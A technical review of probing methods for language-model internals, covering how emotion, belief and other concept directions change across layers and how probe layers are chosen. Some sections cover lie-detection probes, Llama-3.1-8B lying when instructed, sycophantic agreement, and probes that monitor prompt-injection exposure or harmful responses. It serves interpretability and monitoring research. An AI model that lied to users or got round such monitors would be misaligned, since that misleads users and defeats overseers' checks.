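Layer-by-layer curves mean different things for attention heads and for the residual stream. A head's output contains only what that head adds at its layer, while the residual stream accumulates the output of every layer. If a head at layer 15 adds information about Noor's belief and no later head does, a sweep over heads will peak at layer 15, but a sweep over the residual stream may plateau from there to the end. Probes on the residual stream also have far more information to use, which may be one reason why Bortoletto and colleagues could decode truth in the first layers and Zhu and colleagues could not, though they also used different models.

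Most emotion sweeps read the residual stream, so Bortoletto's curves are the closest match. Even those are hard to compare, because the words of a text often reveal its emotion, but no single word in Noor's story reveals her belief. It would be fairer to compare beliefs with emotions that the model has to work out from several parts of the text, such as the emotion of a person who is mentioned again. The signal for that emotion rose only in Claude's later layers. Retrieving "calm" at the word "her" could well involve a lookback like the one that retrieves Carla's coffee.

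Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, conclude that emotional understanding mediates theory of mind. They steered Gemma-3-4B to improve its accuracy on belief questions, which rose from 32.5% to 46.7%. Probes for perceiving and valuing emotions became more active, while probes for questioning and analytical thinking became less active. But steering could have raised both the accuracy and the emotion readings without one causing the other. To show mediation, they would have to keep the emotion readings from changing and find that accuracy no longer improves.

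A single story could provide labels for both belief and emotion. Suppose the key opens a medicine cabinet, and Anna would be frightened to find it missing from the drawer. Ben takes the key in both versions of the story, but Anna is afraid if she sees him take it and calm if she doesn't. Her fear depends on her belief, so the model should need to represent the belief before it can infer the emotion. Probes for both at the same tokens and layers would show whether her belief becomes decodable first, and whether an "afraid" probe responds to Anna's fear or just to the danger she doesn't know about.

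## Does one direction carry the same state through every layer?

A layer sweep cannot show whether its probes at different layers use similar directions. Suppose one probe detects sadness with 95% accuracy at layer 10, and another does so at layer 20. Their directions may be nearly the same or at right angles. If they are at right angles, the layer-10 probe may be useless at layer 20. A change between layers in the direction that separates the same two classes is called a rotation.

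### Comparing directions between layers

Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so directions from different layers share one set of coordinates and researchers can compare them. The usual measure is the cosine. If d₁₀ and d₂₀ are the difference-in-means directions for sadness at the two layers,

cos(d₁₀, d₂₀) = (d₁₀ · d₂₀) / (‖d₁₀‖ ‖d₂₀‖)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions with 3,072 entries each typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so even a cosine of 0.2 or 0.3 means the directions partly align.

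Let Δ be the average of what layers 11 to 20 write for sad texts, minus the average of what they write for the others. Then

d₂₀ = d₁₀ + Δ

The direction rotates unless Δ is zero or lies along d₁₀. Those ten layers probably write several things that differ between sad texts and other texts, such as preparation for a sympathetic reply, so we should expect some rotation.

### Similarities that survive a rotation

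With many emotions, researchers can also compare how the emotions are arranged relative to one another at different layers. Representational similarity analysis computes a table of similarities between every pair of emotion vectors at each layer, then measures how similar two layers' tables are. Sofroniew and colleagues used cosine similarity for both steps. With 171 emotions, each table covers 14,535 pairs.

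Centred kernel alignment (CKA) is closely related, but it uses dot products after subtracting the average vector, so longer vectors count for more. If K_l(e, f) is the dot product of the centred vectors for emotions e and f at layer l,

CKA(l, m) = Σ K_l(e, f) K_m(e, f) / (‖K_l‖ ‖K_m‖)

The sum runs over all pairs of emotions, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. A score of 1 means the two layers have the same arrangement, apart from overall size.

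Neither measure can detect a rotation of all the emotion vectors together. Such a rotation multiplies every vector by a matrix R for which RᵀR is the identity, so

(R vₑ) · (R v_f) = vₑᵀ RᵀR v_f = vₑ · v_f

Rotating all the vectors together leaves their dot products, cosines and both scores unchanged. Suppose the vectors at layer 10 are (1, 0) for happy, (−1, 0) for sad and (0.8, 0.6) for excited. If they have rotated a quarter turn by layer 20, they become (0, 1), (0, −1) and (−0.6, 0.8). Happy and excited still have a cosine of 0.8, and happy and sad are still opposites. But a happiness probe from layer 10 that outputs the first coordinate would, at layer 20, give 0 for both happy and sad, and −0.6 for excited.

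Sofroniew and colleagues compared the emotion vectors at 14 evenly spaced layers in the central part of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The arrangement of the vectors was fairly stable, particularly from the early-middle layers to the late ones. The main directions of variation changed a little more. Arousal, for example, corresponded to a mix of the second and third principal components, depending on the layer.

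The arrangement can stay this stable despite the shift they found in their paired prompts, from the tone of words to the meaning of a situation. Stories about grief and sadness share both vocabulary and events, so the two emotions would have similar vectors whether a layer represented mainly the words or mainly the events. They expect a simple text-embedding model applied to their stories to find a similar arrangement.

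### An unstable valence axis

Van der Ben and colleagues measured the arrangement of the emotions and the direction of valence. In Gemma-4-E4B, the CKA between layers never fell below 0.73 and declined smoothly with the distance between them. Apertus-8B had two stable blocks, at layers 2 to 11 and 22 to 31, separated by a transition where CKA fell as low as 0.33 with Apertus's own stories and 0.58 with Gemma's. This transition occurs at the depth where the main direction of variation begins to match human valence ratings.

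Van der Ben and colleagues also estimated a valence direction at every layer and compared them by cosine similarity. For Apertus-8B on its own stories, no two layers had a cosine above 0.49 in absolute value. They warn that these directions may be noise. With Gemma's stories, layers 2 to 11 of Apertus-8B agreed somewhat, with cosines of 0.35 to 0.57, but later layers did not. Gemma-4-E4B had three groups of layers with related directions, but the cosines reached only about 0.55, even between neighbouring layers.

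Noise seems a likely cause of the apparent rotation, at least in the late layers of Apertus-8B. Nine stories per emotion may be too few to find the direction accurately. In those layers, the main direction of variation correlates well with valence at every layer, and the arrangement of the emotions hardly changes. A true rotation would require each layer to write a new difference between pleasant and unpleasant emotions that outweighs everything earlier layers wrote.

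The way they chose the direction could add to the instability. They used the first principal component in layers where it correlated significantly with valence, and otherwise looked for the direction that correlated best. In the late layers of Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation repeatedly crosses the significance threshold, so the directions in neighbouring layers may have been chosen by different methods. That difference alone could produce some of the low cosines.

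Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar representations at two layers do not guarantee a shared valence direction. The mathematics of rotation supports this conclusion even if their directions are noisy. Their other conclusion, that Gemma preserves valence because its CKA stays high, is less secure, because CKA depends mostly on the largest differences among the emotions. Suppose a difference unrelated to valence accounts for 90% of the variance at two layers, and valence accounts for the remaining 10% at the earlier one. If something unrelated replaces valence at the later layer, the score is still

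0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.99

A researcher can separate rotation from noise by estimating the direction twice at the same layer, using different texts. If the two estimates have a cosine similarity of 0.5, then a cosine similarity of 0.49 between layers is no evidence of rotation.

### Geometric Evolution Maps

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), the largest measurement of rotation, includes a check of this kind. It follows 17 concepts through 29 models without chat training, for a total of 493 concept-model pairs. The models have between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. Henry works for the telecommunications company TELUS but did this research independently. The current version, from August 2026, withdraws several claims made in the May version, including that model size and attention type had an effect.

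Few of the 17 concepts are mental states. Sentiment (positive or negative emotional tone) is the closest to emotion. Certainty concerns how confidently someone asserts something, and deception involves an intention to mislead. Sarcasm and agency (the attribution of intentional action) are also related to mental states. The others include formality, negation, singular and plural, and the order of events. None of the 17 is a particular emotion, such as fear, or a belief that a character holds, so the figures are evidence about representations in general.

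For each concept, Henry used about 250 pairs of passages written by language models, with one passage expressing the concept and the other covering the same topic without it. The direction at each layer is the difference between the two sets' mean activations at the last token. Human raters found problems with the deception pairs, many of which contrast deception with its opposite. Even trained probes separated these pairs less well than those for the other concepts.

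Henry then computed how well each layer separated the two classes and divided the network at the low points in separation. Each region contains one peak, and a concept has 2.21 regions per model on average. The "entry-exit cosine" is the cosine similarity between the directions at a region's first and last layers. It averaged 0.285, and it was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%.

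The direction rotated across layers in every model. The average cosine ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. It was 0.255 in Llama-3.2-3B, for which three studies of emotion found different best layers.

To measure the noise, Henry split the pairs in half and estimated the direction separately from each half at the same layer. In seven models the two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970, far above 0.285. However, Henry made this check at the layer where the classes were furthest apart, and estimates at a region's first layer are probably noisier. If two estimates of the same direction agree at r, each has a cosine of about √r with the true direction. For noise alone to reduce the entry-exit cosine from 1 to 0.285, the estimates at the first layer would have to agree at only

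0.285² / 0.970 ≈ 0.08

This could happen in a network's first layer. Most passages presumably end in a full stop, which by then has had only one attention step to receive information from the rest of the text. But most combinations also have regions that start deeper, so noise is unlikely to explain the whole result.

The value of 0.285 also depends on how the method divides the network. Longer regions have lower cosines (r = −0.53), so different settings would change the average even for the same models. The largest change over a single layer is nearly independent of region length and averaged 0.380, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.62 between neighbouring layers. Henry ignores the sign of every cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no rotation.

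The direction appears only to slow down at the end of a region, although Henry says it settles there. For the 598 regions that had a next layer, the cosine between the direction at the region's end and the direction one layer later averaged 0.828. Henry did not measure whether the direction then persists to the output.

### Two changes with the same cosine

A cosine of 0.285 does not by itself show that a probe from the earlier layer will fail. Suppose the averages for sad and other texts are 4 standard deviations apart at an early layer, the texts in each class vary normally with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the threshold is always halfway between the averages. The early probe then classifies Φ(2), or about 98%, of texts correctly at that layer.

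**The direction rotates.** At a later layer the averages are still 4 apart, but along a new direction whose cosine with the old one is 0.285. A new probe trained there is again 98% accurate. Along the old direction, the averages are only 4 × 0.285 = 1.14 apart, so the old probe's accuracy falls to Φ(0.57), or about 72%. A layer sweep that trains a new probe at each layer would not reveal the rotation, because its accuracy curve would stay flat.

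**The layer adds a new component.** The averages remain 4 apart along the old direction, and later layers add a difference of 13.45 at right angles to it. The cosine between the old and new directions is

4 / √(4² + 13.45²) ≈ 0.285

The old probe ignores the addition and stays 98% accurate. It fails to use the new information but loses none of the old.

In the equation d₂₀ = d₁₀ + Δ, the components of Δ along the old direction and at right angles to it are (−2.86, 3.83) if the direction rotates and (0, 13.45) if later layers only add to it. With the separation fixed, a rotation therefore requires later layers to delete most of what earlier layers wrote, whereas an addition leaves it in place. An addition of 13.45 is large but plausible, since activations usually grow with depth.

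An old probe can also fail when the cosine stays at 1. If later layers add unrelated information along the old direction, raising the standard deviation there from 1 to 3.5, the averages remain 4 apart but the old probe's accuracy again falls to about 72%.

Henry's cosines cannot distinguish these cases. A direct test would apply the probe from a region's first layer at its last layer, after adjusting the threshold, and compare it with a probe trained at the last layer. If the first-layer probe does nearly as well, the low cosine comes mainly from additions.

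### Does the end of a rotation mark a special layer?

Henry's proposal is to take the direction from the end of a region, after most of the rotation, instead of from the peak where the classes are furthest apart. To test it, Henry removed a direction u from the activations at a layer,

h′ = h − (h · u) u

and measured how well the final layer still separated the two classes. Less remaining separation counts as evidence of a better direction. By this measure, removing the directions just after the regions beat removing them at the peaks in 341 of 493 trials, or 69.2%.

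But the layer after a region is nearly always deeper than the region's peak. This gives it an advantage even if settling is irrelevant, because fewer layers remain to rebuild the signal. Henry compared each chosen layer with another at a similar depth, picked without regard to rotation. The chosen layers did better in 263 of 493 trials (53.3%), which is not significantly better than chance (p = 0.456).

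The May version reported an advantage of 32.5 percentage points over layers of matched depth, but it removed directions at several layers on one side of the comparison and at only one on the other. The advantage disappeared once Henry removed directions at the same number of layers on both sides. The new control also has a weakness. A concept's last region always ends at the final layer, so the control for that region is a neighbouring layer inside it, which should perform similarly. The new comparison therefore can't exclude a small benefit from waiting until the direction settles, but there is no longer good evidence for one.

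The remaining experiments ask whether the direction, the layer or the number of layers matters.

| What Henry compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing the concept's direction or a random one | Separation fell by 66.3% on average, against 0.07% for random directions |
| The chosen layers or randomly placed ones | The chosen layers won 169 of 221 trials (76.5%), but fewer than half in three of thirteen models |
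| Choosing the layer on the same texts used for the test or on different ones | The advantage over the peak held in 84.3% and 83.6% of 134 trials |
| One region or several | The deepest region had the largest effect in 40 of 42 cases; removing all regions together helped further in most cases in one model and in no case in two others |
| Removing the direction at one layer or three, near the end of the network | One layer did better by about 4.6 percentage points on average |

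The comparison with random directions is an easy test to pass, because a random direction barely overlaps with anything the model uses. Removing the direction for another concept, such as formality when testing sentiment, would be a harder test. The experiments with several regions are also hard to interpret, because removing a direction at an early layer changes the activations at later layers, so the direction stored for a later region may no longer fit them.

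Henry also found that, in six models, difference-in-means directions from the peak and from the layer after the region classified held-out texts about equally well. The difference in AUROC was 0.0055, with a confidence interval that included zero. For someone who only wants to read a state, following the rotation therefore seems useful mainly for knowing when a direction stops applying.

Gemma 2 2B was an exception in the noise check, where its two estimates of the same direction had a cosine of only 0.760. Removing the estimated direction also left a trained probe's score at about 0.95, whereas in GPT-2 it fell from 0.995 to 0.64. Henry attributes this to Gemma 2 spreading each concept over many more dimensions, which makes 250 pairs too few to estimate the average difference well. Several emotion studies use Gemma 2 models. Researchers who compare emotion directions across the layers of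 these models should therefore split their texts and run this check first.

### Directions that reverse when a model lies

In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) report a different kind of rotation, between two prompts at the same layer. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether statements such as "Antananarivo is a name of a country" were true, with an instruction either to be honest or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the direction from false statements to true ones, labeling the statements by the facts regardless of the model's answers. They then tracked the cosine between the two directions across layers.

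The two directions were nearly parallel in the early layers where true and false statements first separated. They began to diverge at about layer 9 of 32, became orthogonal in the middle layers, and ended up nearly opposite. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the fact and then transforms its representation to follow the instruction.

A similar pattern appeared when the model had to take another person's viewpoint. Alice and Bob sit facing each other with a plant on Alice's left, and the model has to say whether the plant is on Bob's left or right. The directions for left and right started out aligned with Alice's view and later reversed. This is closer to representing what someone else perceives, but the task requires only geometry, not reasoning about emotions or false beliefs.

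Both reversals could occur without any rotation of the original information. Suppose the model keeps the truth of a statement in one component, of size t, and later adds its planned answer in another, of size a. The direction from false to true statements is (t, a) when the model is honest and (t, −a) when it lies, because true statements then lead to the answer "false". The cosine between these directions is

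(t² − a²) / (t² + a²)

The cosine similarity between the two directions is 1 before the model adds the answer, 0 when the truth and answer components are equally large, and −0.8 when the answer component is three times as large. These values reproduce the observed sequence, even though a probe on the truth component would work at every layer. Applying a truth probe trained on early layers to the late layers of the lying runs would test this explanation. In the viewpoint task, one could seat Bob beside Alice so that their answers match. The directions should then stay aligned if the reversal reflects only the answer.

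The statistical support also varies. Yang and colleagues measured the largest drop (at most 2) in the cosine between a layer in the first half of the network and one in the second half, then shuffled the labels to see how large a drop would occur by chance.

| Task | Average drop | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | 1.45 | Below 0.0001 |
| Another person's viewpoint | 1.40 | Below 0.0001 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong opinion | 1.16 | 0.632 |
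| Questions the model usually gets wrong, compared with ones it knows | 0.88 | 0.0003 |

Agreement with a wrong opinion was supposed to show rotation, but the drop was no larger than with shuffled labels. There was also a significant drop for questions the model gets wrong, which were meant to be a negative control. The results for lying and viewpoint are therefore much better supported than the paper's general claim that rotation occurs whenever a model transforms a known representation.

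Yang and colleagues also copied the outputs of attention heads from lying runs into honest ones. Copying the outputs of a few heads, mainly in layers 13 to 15, changed both the answer and the angle between the directions. They rightly infer that the two changes have a common cause, since the experiment does not show that the rotation itself produces the lie.

Reading several layers together can reveal more than reading the direction at a single layer. Yang and colleagues projected each run's activations onto three directions at every layer and trained a classifier to distinguish honest answers, successful lies and failed attempts to lie. The classifier was 90% accurate, and 77% accurate on instructions it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing. Honest answers and failed lies are both truthful, so the classifier had to detect the instruction to lie, as well as the answer, to tell them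 apart.

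## How can a probe at a single layer miss a state or assign it to the wrong source?

Suppose a user is frightened and a probe at layer 12 outputs "calm". Attention may not yet have brought the frightening part of the message to that token, or the token may belong to the assistant's calm reply. The probe may also have learned to detect soothing words. A correct output can also mislead, since the information may have been in the activations since layer 5, or the researcher may have picked layer 12 for a score that was partly luck. Each of these errors needs its own test, and probing more layers corrects only some of them.

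### A layer too early for the context

In the first few layers, a token's vector mostly reflects the token itself. A probe there can score well if most test texts can be classified without context, but fail on a text like the Tylenol prompt, where only later layers represent the danger.

Choosing layers automatically doesn't always prevent this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a procedure based on validation data picked layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, an 80-layer model, for two lie probes. On most evaluations, probes at those layers separated lies from honest statements weakly or hardly better than chance. The researchers used layers 22 and 36 for their main results instead, which helped on only some evaluations. The layer-22 probe scored 0.86 on one and 0.17 on another. If these are AUROC values, 0.17 means that the probe mostly ranked the examples in the wrong order.

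Paired prompts like the Tylenol ones can show whether a layer is too early. For example, a user writes either "My sister had her baby" or "My sister was in a crash", and then "She called from the hospital this morning". If an emotion probe at "morning" gives both versions the same score at layer 4 but different scores at layer 15, layer 4 is too early to read this context at that token. Comparing the scores at the full stop would show whether the information had reached that token at an earlier layer.

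### A token that belongs to another speaker

Take a set of dialogues in which each speaker is angry half the time and calm half the time, and the two share an emotion in 90% of dialogues. A researcher labels each dialogue with the user's emotion and trains a probe on the assistant's tokens. Suppose the activations there contain only the assistant's emotion. The probe learns to output that, and is right whenever the two emotions match:

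accuracy = P(assistant's emotion = user's emotion) = 0.9

The probe also scores 90% on held-out dialogues from the same source, so an ordinary test set doesn't expose the error. If the researcher assigns the two emotions independently, they match only half the time, and accuracy falls to chance (50%).

A probe can miss the user's emotion and attribute the assistant's emotion to the user even when the layer contains both. Suppose the assistant's tokens also carry a weaker signal that matches the user's emotion 70% of the time, with errors unrelated to the assistant's emotion. The best probe for the original dialogues weights each signal by its log-odds, which gives ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 for the assistant's emotion and ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 for the weaker signal, so it follows the assistant's emotion whenever the two disagree. Its accuracy is therefore still 90% on the original dialogues and 50% on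 the independent ones, although a probe retrained on the independent dialogues would reach 70%.

A layer sweep with such a probe would show the depth at which the assistant's emotion becomes readable, but would mislabel that emotion as the user's. The easiest way to detect this error is to score the mismatched dialogues separately. A probe that follows the assistant scores 0% on the 10% of dialogues where the emotions differ. Sofroniew and colleagues avoided the problem by assigning both speakers' emotions at random.

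Role-play by the model can have a similar effect. Jeong took emotion vectors from third-person descriptions because earlier experiments had found that role-play and first-person writing can shift the vectors' direction. A vector from first-person text may encode both the character's emotion and the fact that the model is playing a character.

### Information carried forward from earlier layers

A probe may do best at a layer that only retains or strengthens what earlier layers computed. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell the layer that forms a concept from layers that only retain it.

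They trained difference-in-means probes at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, using the last token of each text. A probe's score is the weighted sum θ · h. They averaged it over the positive texts, such as the toxic ones, and looked for the layer where this average rises most steeply:

belief layer = the layer l with the largest S(l) − S(l − 1), where S(l) is the average of θ · h(l) over the positive texts

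Accuracy at that layer must also be within 2 to 8% of its peak. Palit and colleagues consider the belief layer the point where the model is "actively constructing the concept direction rather than merely carrying it forward". The name does not refer to what a speaker believes.

| Belief layer, with the probe's accuracy there | Truthfulness | Reasoning | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
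| Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) | Layer 14, 88.2% | Layer 15, 87.6% | Layer 21, 80.1% | Layer 22, 90.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | Layer 1, 55.2% | Layer 9, 76.5% | Layer 15, 63.0% | Layer 14, 90.9% |

The criterion works in a simple case. Suppose the average score at five successive layers is 0, 0, 10, 11 and 12, and accuracy rises from 89% at the third layer to 91% at the fifth. Choosing the layer with the steepest rise in average score correctly gives the third, whereas choosing the layer with the highest accuracy gives the fifth.

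However, the score can rise for reasons unrelated to the concept. It is an average over only the positive texts, so if a layer adds 20 to the scores of toxic and harmless texts alike, the average rises by 20 although the two are no easier to tell apart. Activations also tend to grow with depth. If they double in length from one layer to the next, the scores double too, which could favour late layers such as 21 and 22. Dividing the gap between the two class averages by the spread within each class would remove both problems.

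A change in the probe's direction can also raise the score. If w(l) is what layer l adds to the vector and each layer has its own direction,

S(l) − S(l − 1) = average of [θ(l) · w(l) + (θ(l) − θ(l − 1)) · h(l − 1)]

Only the first term measures what the layer wrote. The second comes from rotation, and depends on information that was already there.

The study's own results also suggest that layer 22 is more likely to amplify toxicity than to form it. Palit and colleagues traced the sources of each probe's score with a cross-layer transcoder, a sparse network whose features at one layer can account for the output of later layers' feed-forward steps. For toxicity in Gemma-2-2B, most of the signal came from two features at layer 0, one that responded to insults about people's mental capacity and another that responded to expletives and slurs. When either was present, the predicted score shifted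 by more than 17 points. In example prompts, the features behind the score also changed little from one layer to the next after layers 8 to 12.

In Llama-3.2-1B, the belief layer for truthfulness is layer 1, where the probe is 55.2% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The model seems unlikely to have formed a concept of truth by that layer. The probe's accuracy barely changes across layers, so almost any layer is close enough to the peak to qualify as the belief layer.

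For reasoning in Gemma-2-2B, the average score is below its starting level from layer 6 to layer 14, so the steepest rise, at layer 15, is a recovery from a dip. All the test prompts have negative scores at layer 15. Palit and colleagues interpret this as the probe detecting the absence of reasoning, but the sign of a raw score means little without the probe's threshold, because anything that both classes share can push all the scores below zero.

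The belief layer is therefore a reasonable place to start, but identifying it does not show where a concept forms. A stronger test would remove the concept's direction from the activations that enter layer 22 and check whether layer 22 writes it again. If it doesn't, the layer was probably amplifying information it had received.

### Word cues

A probe that detects emotion words can make an early layer look best. Suppose an early-layer probe classifies texts as sad or not sad with 95% accuracy when they contain an emotion word and 50% accuracy when they don't, while a later-layer probe is 88% accurate on both kinds of text. If 90% of the test texts contain an emotion word, the early probe scores 90.5% and the early layer looks best. If only half do, the same probe scores 72.5% and the later layer looks best.

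A similar effect may explain a result in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), which probed every layer of GPT-2 small and BERT-base for social bias. In five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, the probe worked best at layer 1 or 2. The evidence for bias in these texts consisted of marker words, which early layers represent most clearly.

Matching texts by topic doesn't remove word cues. Palit and colleagues trained their toxicity probe on pairs of sentences, one toxic and one rewritten to be polite, and argue that the probe cannot rely on topical keywords. But the rewriting removes the insults, so the probe can still use them to identify the toxic sentence, as the two features at layer 0 suggest. For sentiment in film reviews, the most informative feature appeared in 87 of 100 prompts and was about equally active on positive and negative reviews, so it seems to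 detect film reviews in general.

Earlier reports found that middle layers attend to emotionally loaded words, but Keeman points out that this can't be distinguished from keyword detection. To check whether a probe relies on word cues, a researcher can test the same probe on texts without emotion words, such as Keeman's vignettes. These present grief as bereavement, a ruined career and the end of a relationship, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting death. The researcher can also report a text-only baseline beside the layer curve.

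Other properties of a text can also act as cues. *Architecture Determines Observability in Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) used probes to predict the quality of a model's next-token decisions. Controlling for the model's confidence in its output removed an average of 57.7% of the probes' raw signal across 13 models. An emotion probe could have a similar problem if the sad texts are more predictable than the happy ones.

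### A best layer chosen on the data used to report it

Suppose probes at all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher tests each one on 200 texts. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 points. If the layers erred independently, the luckiest of the 32 would on average be about 2.07 standard errors above the truth, so the best layer would score about

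70 + 2.07 × 3.24 ≈ 76.7%

Real layers share a residual stream and the same test texts, so their errors tend to coincide. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which makes it 3.0 points at ρ = 0.8 and 2.1 points at ρ = 0.9.

The gains measured in language models are even smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers per model and found that picking the layer that scored best on the test data raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on the task.

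The effect can be much larger in other kinds of models. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) studied networks trained on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. Choosing the layer on separate data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in one case. In 9 of 36 cases, an intermediate layer that had seemed better than the output layer turned out to be worse. The numbers may not carry over to language models, which differ in many ways, but these reversals show that a peak at an intermediate layer can come entirely from choosing the layer on the same data used to score it.

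When a researcher picks the highest-scoring layer, the location of the peak is less reliable than its height. In the example with 32 equally good layers, the top score is only a few points too high, but the layer that gets it is arbitrary. A researcher can detect this by choosing the best layer separately on each half of the test texts, or by repeating the choice on many random resamples of the texts. If the best layer changes from 9 to 23, the data do not support calling either one the best.

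### Layer 24 in a study of "states of mind"

*Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (Zhao, 2025) reports results for a single selected layer. The study uses 636 short, mostly first-person sentences, each scored from −5 to 5 and assigned to one of seven tiers, from "collapse" (despair and self-blame) to "unity" (compassion and peace). For the chat model Qwen2.5-3B, Zhao read the last token at layer 24 because that layer best reflected the annotations in a preliminary sweep.

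A linear probe on layer 24 explained 78% of the variance in the scores, compared with 44% for word counts, and identified the tier for 61.5% of sentences, compared with 47.3% for word counts. Zhao also shuffled the labels 200 times, and the probe always did better with the real labels (p = 1/201 ≈ 0.005, the lowest value possible with 200 shuffles).

The shuffling kept the activations fixed and does not appear to have repeated the choice of layer, so the p-value strictly applies only to a layer chosen in advance. Zhao could correct this by computing the score at every candidate layer for each shuffle and keeping the highest. The result would almost certainly hold, because a lucky choice of layer might add a few points, while the lead over word counts is 14 points for the tiers and larger for the scores.

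So the study gives good evidence that at least one layer of Qwen2.5-3B carries information about these labels beyond word counts. It does not show that layer 24 is special, because a neighbouring or much earlier layer might have done nearly as well. Four sentence-embedding models, which turn a whole sentence into one vector, also predicted the tiers better with linear probes (66.4 to 72.9%).

Zhao's choice of layer is a bigger problem for the claims about geometry. The preliminary sweep rated layers partly on how well the tiers separated and clustered, and the study then concludes that the activations form an ordered spectrum, with most confusion between neighbouring tiers. A layer without this structure would not have been chosen, so the finding may not be typical of the model. Reporting the same measures for every layer, or choosing the layer on half of the sentences and mapping the other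 half, would resolve this.

### Full sweeps and separate data for choosing a layer

Testing every layer and putting an interval around each score shows how much the choice of layer matters. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared the layer it had used with the best layer in a sweep, for three concepts in three models. The largest gap between the two was 0.006 AUROC, and their 95% intervals overlapped in every case. Choosing the direction on one half of the held-out data and reporting its score on the other half barely changed the results.

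Overlapping confidence intervals can hide a real difference between layers tested on the same texts, so it is better to compare the layers text by text. Suppose two probes are each about 75% accurate on 200 texts, and exactly one probe is right on 20 of those texts. Treating the scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of 4.3 points, but the paired comparison gives √20 / 200, or 2.2 points. A 2-point lead would mean that one probe was right on 12 of the 20 texts and the other on 8, which could easily happen by chance.

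With limited data, a researcher can make a coarser claim. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* uses only 215 prompts in 16 categories, so it compares early, middle and late layers and avoids exact rankings.

Choosing the layer on separate data removes the bias in the reported score. *Character Information in Language Models* divides its data into three parts. It picks the layer that did best on two parts, reports that layer's accuracy on the third, and repeats this until each part has been the third once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects the layer by cross-validation on the training texts and takes the earliest layer if several tie.

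The data used to choose the layer also have to resemble the texts the probe will later be used on, as the lie probes at layers 4 and 5 illustrate. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) trained probes on medical facts in textbook language and tested them on other styles. AUROC fell by 0.095 on average when the researchers picked the best layer for each style, but by 0.160 when they picked one layer using only textbook language. The larger drop is the better estimate for anyone who must choose a layer before knowing how users will write.

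An untrained copy of the model is another useful control. In the EEG study, the largest peak that survived separate selection also appeared in a network with random weights, so it came from the architecture rather than from training. For emotion, probing an untrained copy would show how much of a layer curve comes just from the words passing through the network.

### Learned weights over layers

A probe can also read many layers at once, which prevents it from missing a state that only some of them carry. The oldest method in this line of work is the weighted average that Tenney and colleagues applied to BERT in 2019:

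h = γ Σ s(l) h(l), where the weights s(l) are positive and add up to 1

The probe learns the layer weights s(l) together with its own parameters. The sum Σ l · s(l) gives the average layer it relies on. But a layer may receive a large weight even if it only carries the information forward.

Their second measure deals with this. They trained one probe on layer 0 alone, another on layers 0 and 1, and so on, and gave each layer credit only for the improvement it brought. With Δ(l) as the improvement from adding layer l,

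expected layer = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l)

Suppose accuracy is 55% with layer 0, 75% after adding layer 1, 85% after adding layer 2 and still 85% after adding layer 3. The expected layer is (1 × 20 + 2 × 10 + 3 × 0) / 30 ≈ 1.3. Layer 3 has zero weight in this average, even if a probe on layer 3 alone would also reach 85%. *Derivational Probing* (2025) still builds on this measure to study how models assemble the structure of a sentence.

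Word cues still affect the result, because early layers solve the easy cases and this lowers the expected layer. Rotation is also a problem, because the probe uses one direction for the average across layers, while the direction that represents a state can change from layer to layer. If the direction for sadness at layer 20 is the opposite of the one at layer 10, the two contributions can cancel.

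### Joined layers and ensembles

Joining the layers' activations into one long vector avoids that cancellation, since the probe can use a different direction at each layer. But it also makes overfitting more likely. For Llama-3.2-3B, a joined vector of the embeddings and all 28 layers has 89,088 entries, while Bollepally and colleagues had 3,200 training texts.

An ensemble trains a separate probe at each layer and averages their outputs. If the probes' errors have equal variance and a correlation of ρ, averaging n probes leaves this share of the variance:

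ρ + (1 − ρ) / n

With ten probes and a correlation of 0.9, 91% of the variance remains. An ensemble of neighbouring layers should therefore help only slightly.

Direct comparisons of single-layer and multi-layer probes from 2026 give mixed results, and none of them concerns a speaker's emotion or belief. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a model has read instructions hidden in outside material. Joining three adjacent layers lowered the average AUROC of linear probes from 0.964 to 0.956. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on all layers did about as well on a safety task as one on a single layer at 80% of the model's depth. A small neural probe did worse with all layers than with one.

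*ForeSight* (2026) reports that a method using several layers predicts whether a response will be harmful much better than a single layer does. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 73.1, against 59.9 for the single layer reported as best. But the method also selects the most relevant entries of each activation, and in Mistral-7B that selection alone raised F1 from 80.0 to 86.7. The single-layer comparison is also odd, because a probe on the last layer scored 60.9, higher than the layer reported as best. A fair test would apply the same selection of entries to one layer and to several.

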